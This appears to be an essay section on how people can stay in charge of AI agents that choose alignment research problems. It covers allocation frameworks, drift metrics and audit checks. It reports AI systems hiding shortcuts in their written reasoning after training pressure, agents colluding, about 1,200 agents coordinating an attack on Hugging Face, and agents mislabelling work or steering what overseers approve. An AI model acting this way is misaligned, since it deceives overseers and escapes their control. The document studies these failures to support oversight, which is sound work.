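A debate covers only the problems the agents bring to it. To notice what the agents have left out, people can write their own list of important problems before seeing the proposals. Reading a long, well-argued list first may make it harder to think of other problems.

Experiments on factual questions already use a similar order. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people record their own verdict and confidence before they hear from the AI. Gottweis and colleagues also had experts write down their best hypothesis for each of 15 research goals. These records let researchers compare people's judgements with the AI's, but neither study tested whether people choose better problems when they write a list first.

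Two independent lists can also give a rough idea of how many problems are missing from both. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by seeing how many animals from one catch turn up in the next. If people list $n_1$ problems, the agent lists $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If people list 12 problems, the agent lists 20, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The two lists contain 24 different problems, so about six are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because people and models learn from the same literature and tend to overlook the same things. The comparison still takes little effort, and reviewers can start by asking why the agent left out the four problems that only the people listed.

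### Can reviewers rely on the agent's reasons?

A proposal comes with reasons, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have doubted for some time whether this text shows why the agent chose one problem over another, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) suggests. The text would be very useful to reviewers if it did.

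Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then used 61% fewer terms associated with shortcuts, but it kept taking them. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

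According to the Google safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also became 26% more common. If both figures count the same shortcuts, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, but the comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

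Reviewers could create the same pressure by accident. Suppose an agent writes that it prefers the citation study because it would be easy to finish, and a reviewer rejects the proposal for that reason. If the laboratory trains the agent on such decisions, the agent may stop mentioning ease while still choosing easy problems. Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. A laboratory could do the same by having a separate team read the agent's reasoning and withholding it from the reviewers whose decisions are used for training.

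Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such mistake. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) found that better underlying models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though it calls its measures imperfect. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think this has already begun with OpenAI's Astra.

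People can check the reasons an agent gives for proposing a problem. If the agent says that invented citations affect more users than deception does, people can look for data on how many users each affects. This tests whether the reason is true, but not whether it is why the agent chose the problem.

Reviewers can test whether an agent's stated reasons explain its choice of problem by changing something that shouldn't matter and asking fresh copies of the agent to choose again. They might reverse the order of the options, or mention that a different company would benefit. If the choice changes but the agent gives equally confident reasons each time, those reasons don't explain the choice. The test takes little effort, but it can reveal only the influences that reviewers think to vary.

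## How can people stay in charge of a whole research programme?

A reviewer can approve twenty good proposals in a row and still end up with a bad research programme, for instance if all twenty are about invented citations. Someone also has to decide how much effort each problem deserves, and check later where the effort went. Nobody can read everything that thousands of agents produce, but Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that staying in control of research is different from keeping up with it. No chess player can follow what a chess program is doing, yet people still decide what chess programs are for. If people stop choosing the direction of research, the choice passes to the agents and the few organisations that run them.

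### Who should choose, and by what standard?

Polanyi (1962) argues in *The Republic of Science* that nobody should direct science as a whole. He compares research to assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. Few pieces fit together if each helper takes an equal share and works alone, and a team directed by one person can do no better than that person. The team is fastest when all the helpers can see the puzzle and each looks for the next piece to place. Polanyi says scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading each other's results and choosing problems that suit their abilities.

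Polanyi had watched an attempt at central planning fail. In 1945, Britain's Royal Society asked its committees to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped write the chemistry list but found it too vague and trivial to support. The society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, with almost no effect. This is one episode, told by an opponent of the plan, but it suggests that committees may struggle to spot what a field is missing.

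On Polanyi's view, a laboratory should let its agents choose their own problems and make sure they can see each other's results. But his argument depends on scientists knowing different things and judging each other independently. Copies of one model know mostly the same things, and agents that could see each other's scores have converged on an approach that scored well early. Polanyi also excluded the work of industrial and government laboratories, which serves purposes from outside science. Alignment research has such a purpose, so his argument doesn't directly apply to it.

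Kitcher, who modelled how scientists divide themselves between approaches, later proposed a standard for the whole research agenda. He calls science "well-ordered" if scientists pursue the questions that ideal representatives of everyone affected would choose. *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the representatives would choose. They learn about the options and each other's needs, then agree on which issues matter and how much. Impartial experts estimate the chances of success, an arbitrator draws up possible agendas, and the representatives vote. The discussion doesn't have to take place, as long as research matches the outcome it would have had.

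Nobody knows what the representatives would decide. Kitcher thinks they would have each disease studied in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how easy it is to treat. But Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, objects that they might just as well favour the people who are worst off, and that no such rule could compare medicine with cosmology. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, rejects the arguments for using the standard at all. Despite these objections, people can still use the standard more modestly, to compare two actual agendas. As Larroulet Philippi notes, citing the economist Amartya Sen, people can often recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection looks like.

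If the proposer is an AI system, Kitcher's steps could be split between the system and people. The system could estimate chances of success and draw up several agendas, while people decide what matters and vote. A laboratory could also have a model simulate the whole discussion, but nobody could check whether the simulation had reached the right answer.

The third standard is more practical. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 to help decide which causes to fund, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. It compares problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the three multiply. If solving a problem would be worth $S$, doubling the effort on it would solve a fraction $T$, and it now receives effort $R$, then

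$$\text{value of one more unit of effort} \approx \frac{S \times T}{R}$$

Suppose that solving sycophancy is worth 100, that it receives 50 units of computing, and that doubling this would solve 20% of the problem. An extra unit is then worth 0.4 (20% of 100, divided by 50). Understanding what a model's goals are might be worth 1,000 and receive only 10 units, but doubling that would solve just 2% of the problem. An extra unit is then worth 2, so it is more valuable here than on sycophancy. If the 2% is really 0.2%, the value falls to 0.2 and the extra unit is more valuable on sycophancy. 80,000 Hours considers the share of a problem that doubling would solve the hardest of the three factors to estimate.

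An AI proposer could exploit the test, intentionally or not. Carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so an agent that both defines and scores the problems can make almost any problem it favours score better than the others. People should therefore fix the definitions before scoring begins. They also need to update $R$ often, because a laboratory can move a thousand agents to a neglected problem overnight. In the example, understanding goals stops being the better choice once it receives 50 units. The formula also assumes diminishing returns to effort, which is wrong for problems that need a minimum amount of work before anything succeeds.

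### Which problems are suitable to hand over?

An important problem may still be a bad one to give to agents. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* proposes five criteria for alignment research. The table applies them to the same two directions.

| Criterion | Reducing sycophancy | Understanding what a model's goals are |
|---|---|---|
| How easily can poor work look good? | Fairly easily, if there are few benchmarks | Very easily |
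| Can many agents work in parallel? | Yes | Only until they reach a shared obstacle |
| Does it break into short tasks? | Yes | Some experiments do, but the central question doesn't |
| How quickly does it help to align superhuman AI? | Probably slowly | Probably faster, if it succeeds |
| Will AI companies see its value? | Yes | Less readily |

The post illustrates the first criterion with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A few years ago, researchers could explain perhaps 40% to 60% of what produced a behaviour. This looked like progress, but the part that matters may appear only when 99% or more is explained. The work could therefore mislead without being wrong or dishonest. The field corrected itself partly because other researchers objected, but AI agents could produce such work much faster than people could object to it.

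Research can meet the second or third criterion without meeting the other. For example, many agents can build training datasets at the same time, even if each dataset takes weeks. On the fourth criterion, the post compares two ways to prevent scheming: making a model robust against every kind of attack, or finding the parts of the model that represent its objectives and protecting those. According to the post, the second will probably be much faster if agents speed up both equally. The last criterion matters because AI companies will probably control most of the agents, and a promising theory that their staff don't find convincing will get little computing power.

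Sycophancy scores higher on four of the five criteria, but those four are mostly about how easy the work is to delegate. Only the fourth is about how much it would achieve. A laboratory that added up the scores would therefore move effort towards convenient problems, as an agent that follows measurable progress would. The criteria are more useful for deciding who should work on a problem. Agents could do most of the work on sycophancy. Experienced people could then work on models' goals, with agents running the experiments that have clear results.

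### Reserving a share for people's questions

The simplest way to protect a problem that does badly on such criteria is to reserve some computing for questions that people choose. In the earlier illustration of drift, research on deception fell from 50% of the effort to 12% in five rounds. If the laboratory had reserved 20% of its computing for that research and let the agent divide the rest by the same rule, the research would still have received about 30% after five rounds.

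Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, make a similar case for human research. They compare a study of a popular English-language system with a study of AI-driven news in a language with few speakers, for which there is no dataset or agreed measure of success. A panel could reasonably call the English study more feasible. But if panels keep choosing the studies that are most ready to start, the smaller language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. Trattner and LaRosa want funders to support worthwhile questions even when researchers can't yet write a competitive application to study them.

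A reserve of computing time works only if agents can't use it for something else, and instructing them not to may not be enough. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites an experiment with simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion between agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written instructions not to collude made no reliable difference. Agents may behave differently in a laboratory than in a market, but the result is a reason to enforce the reserve in the software that allocates computing time. The laboratory also has to reserve people's time, because someone has to judge the results when a question has no benchmark.

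### What funding lotteries show

Reviewers can usually recognise the best and worst proposals, but have trouble ranking those in between. In one study, 43 reviewers scored the same 25 American medical grant applications and hardly agreed, according to 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese article on funding lotteries. Since 2022, Switzerland's national science foundation has been able to draw lots between applications near the funding line that its reviewers can't separate. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) argues for lotteries on the grounds that luck has always played a part in choosing between applications above a certain quality.

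The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, uses chance more widely. Its reviewers check whether each application for a small grant is good enough, and about 60% pass. A draw then decides which of those get funded. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70% after the academy introduced the draw, and that the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know what research the grants will produce.

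A New Zealand funder has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39, so the study found no clear effect but couldn't rule out a large one. It compared funding with no funding, so it doesn't show whether a lottery picks better projects than reviewers do. It does show that a laboratory can also use lotteries to measure what its funding achieves, because chance creates two comparable groups.

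If AI proposals are chosen by lottery, an agent gains nothing by polishing a proposal that is already above the threshold. But an agent can improve its odds by writing more proposals, a problem that matters more with agents than with people. If 90 of the 100 acceptable proposals are about invented citations, a simple draw gives citations about 90% of the money. The laboratory should therefore fix each problem's share first and draw only among proposals on the same problem. Critics also object that a lottery can't account for how a project fits with existing knowledge, whereas an expert can. That is a good reason to limit the draw to close calls. The weighted draw for spreading agents across projects is different because it lets an agent's judgement affect the odds.

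### Separate agendas, renewal and stopping

The people who decide how much of the programme goes to each problem can ask models from several companies to each write an agenda without seeing the others, and can write one themselves. Differences between the agendas show reviewers where to look more closely, such as when one gives deception 30% and another gives it 5%. Agreement among the models is less informative because they share many preferences.

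Each line of research can also have an end date, when it stops unless someone renews it, ideally a person with no stake in the work already done. Normally, a project continues until someone makes a case for ending it. End dates would help with the failure that Menon and colleagues saw in trading agents, which started on a new goal but kept the investments from the old one. However, frequent renewal dates may favour small, safe projects that can show results in time. Asaria and colleagues suggest testing this with agents, because a laboratory can run the same programme with different time limits.

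Finally, someone needs the authority to stop a line of work between renewals. Errors and drift are the obvious reasons to stop, but Gusev and Bernal Neira note that a result can also be dangerous because it is correct. When researchers redirected a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules, it generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known nerve agents. Reviewers doing an ordinary check for correctness and novelty would have had no reason to object.

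Stopping is hardest when the work is going well and people have come to depend on it. Gusev and Bernal Neira therefore recommend deciding in advance what to do when agents reach each level of ability, and defining those levels by measurements that people can repeat on every new model. A laboratory could make a similar commitment about its agenda, such as pausing new projects if too much of the effort has moved without approval.

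### Measuring how far the effort has moved

That commitment needs a number. Suppose the mandate gives 40% of the effort to deception, 40% to sycophancy and 20% to invented citations. If $m_i$ is the mandated share of problem $i$ and $a_i$ its actual share, the share of effort that has moved is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |a_i - m_i|$$

Halving the sum avoids double-counting each unit that moves from one problem to another. If the actual shares of the three problems are 70%, 20% and 10%, the differences are 30, 20 and 10 percentage points. They add up to 60, so $D$ is 30%.

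People should compare the actual shares with the mandate, not with the previous month's shares. If 5% of the effort moves in the same direction every month, each month's change looks harmless, but after six months $D$ is 30%. Whenever the principals approve a change, they update the mandate, so that $D$ counts only movement they haven't approved.

In a small programme, the mix of projects will shift somewhat by chance. If a laboratory picked 20 equally large projects at random, with chances of 40%, 40% and 20% for the three categories, $D$ would average about 12%. With 200 projects, it would average about 4%. $D$ also depends on how the projects are classified. An agent could label a study of citations as work on deception, since an invented citation deceives the reader, and $D$ would stay at zero. Someone other than the agent should therefore classify a random sample of the projects. Even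 then, $D$ can't reveal a shift within a category, such as from deliberate deception to careless exaggeration, or a problem that the mandate left out.

### Institutions for thousands of agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests turned a shared software service into a message board. Many of them used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, they had task assigners, separate workstreams and rules for vetoes. Asaria and colleagues conclude that a large population of agents will organise itself even if nobody designs the organisation, so people should design it.

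Their proposal borrows from scientific institutions. A few hundred agents act as principal investigators, each with a lasting identity, a record of past work and a tolerance for risk. Some prefer unusual projects, some extend promising results, and some try to refute other agents' findings. A person, called the mayor, issues a call for proposals with a topic, a budget and a time limit. Each investigator can apply or argue in writing against doing the work. Three AI judges then score every proposal separately. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work justifies the resources it needs, and the third whether the potential results justify the risk of failure. The best proposals receive computing time, and each funded investigator directs a group of around a hundred agents.

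The mayor chooses the initial mix of investigators and controls the calls for proposals, which laboratories receive them, how the judges assess proposals, and the total amount of computing, but never assigns a project. The mayor is therefore a kind of funding body, and has the same limits as one when no agent proposes an important question.

Asaria and colleagues have run the system with about ten thousand agents. In several calls, the investigators filed roughly 150 proposals and received a few tens of grants. The first call was only for better ways to train language models. The agents chose to study "growth", which means building a model from a smaller trained one. One laboratory reported that this reached the same quality with about 30% less computing, but other laboratories in the system tested the claim and didn't all agree. No one outside the project has reviewed the papers, and no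 one has compared the system with a simpler arrangement on the same budget, so it is too early to say whether the institutions improved the research.

The run shows that a person can approve every step and still follow the agents' lead. The mayor wrote each later call in response to the agents' papers, so the calls narrowed as the agents' work did. This wasn't drift in the strict sense, because a person decided on each call, but the agents had largely determined the choices available. When a call named no direction, the laboratories proposed unrelated topics, so an occasional open call may be an easy remedy.

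The number of proposals is another problem. One small call attracted nearly a hundred, because an agent can write a proposal with almost no effort. Human funders may be facing something similar. In its latest round for early-career scientists, the European Research Council received 7,710 applications, about 60% more than a year earlier, for 373 grants (Think Ordo!, *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus*, 2026). The council had also widened its eligibility rules, so AI's part in the increase is unclear. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications, capping them, or screening them before full review.

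They regard the pool of computing as the natural point of human control, because agents could rewrite the calls, the invitations and the judges' instructions, which are all text, but could not change the size of the pool. However, cutting a single pool slows research on deception as much as research on citations. Separate pools for each problem would give people equally firm control over how effort is divided, but only for the resources that the system tracks. In one funded project, for example, an agent found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results.

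### Research that its authors may not understand

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has had to deal with researchers losing control in a similar way. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. A field needs people who can identify the natural next questions, and authors who work this way may be unable to do so.

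STOC therefore limits each author to five submissions for its 2027 meeting. Authors must be human, give their names and post their papers publicly. They may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, why it matters and how the proof works. The conference's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers skip the video, but also allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

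The organisers call these rules experiments. They had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, after about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC lists 1,665. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the limit, so the total doesn't show whether it helped, though it does show that a limit per person can't contain the volume if more people take part. ICLR, the machine-learning conference, explains that it has chosen different limits of 20 papers per author and one for newcomers. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026), the computer scientist Uriel Feige instead proposes sorting theory papers into separate tracks.

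A laboratory could apply the idea of the video earlier, before it spends money on a line of research. Each line would need a human sponsor who can explain without notes why the question matters and what would make the laboratory drop it. A cap on how many lines one person can sponsor would stop the explanations from becoming superficial. A good explanation would show that somebody understands the choice, but not that it is right. The requirement would also hold back important questions that nobody understands yet, so the laboratory might exempt a small share of its computing from this rule.

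### What control costs

The most visible drawback is delay. If a committee that meets every two weeks must approve each project, and a project takes two days, agents spend the other 12 days, or 86% of their time, waiting. Approving each line of work's share of effort in advance avoids most of the delay, because agents can start the next project within the same share. The committee then only has to change the shares, renew a line of work or stop one.

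Human control also brings in human bias. The share of research reserved for people to choose may go to senior staff's favourite topics, or to problems that suit the company's products. People also judge alignment proposals unreliably, so some of the reserve will fund poor questions. A laboratory should keep the same records of people's choices as of the agents', and let outsiders choose part of the reserve. If the agents' questions keep turning out better, the laboratory can shrink the reserve.

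Approval can also become a formality, particularly if AI decides what people get to see. In a British call for cybersecurity research, AI removed half of the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). People could choose the winners only from the remaining half. After a backlash, the funder agreed to look at every application again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

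If reviewers approve nearly every plan, they may have stopped paying attention, or the agents' plans may be good. A laboratory can find out which by occasionally inserting a plan that clearly doesn't serve the programme's purpose, such as one that quietly ends all work on deception. A reviewer who catches such plans half the time has only a 3% chance of missing five in a row. If all five get through, people are no longer in charge of that programme, even if they still have formal authority over it.
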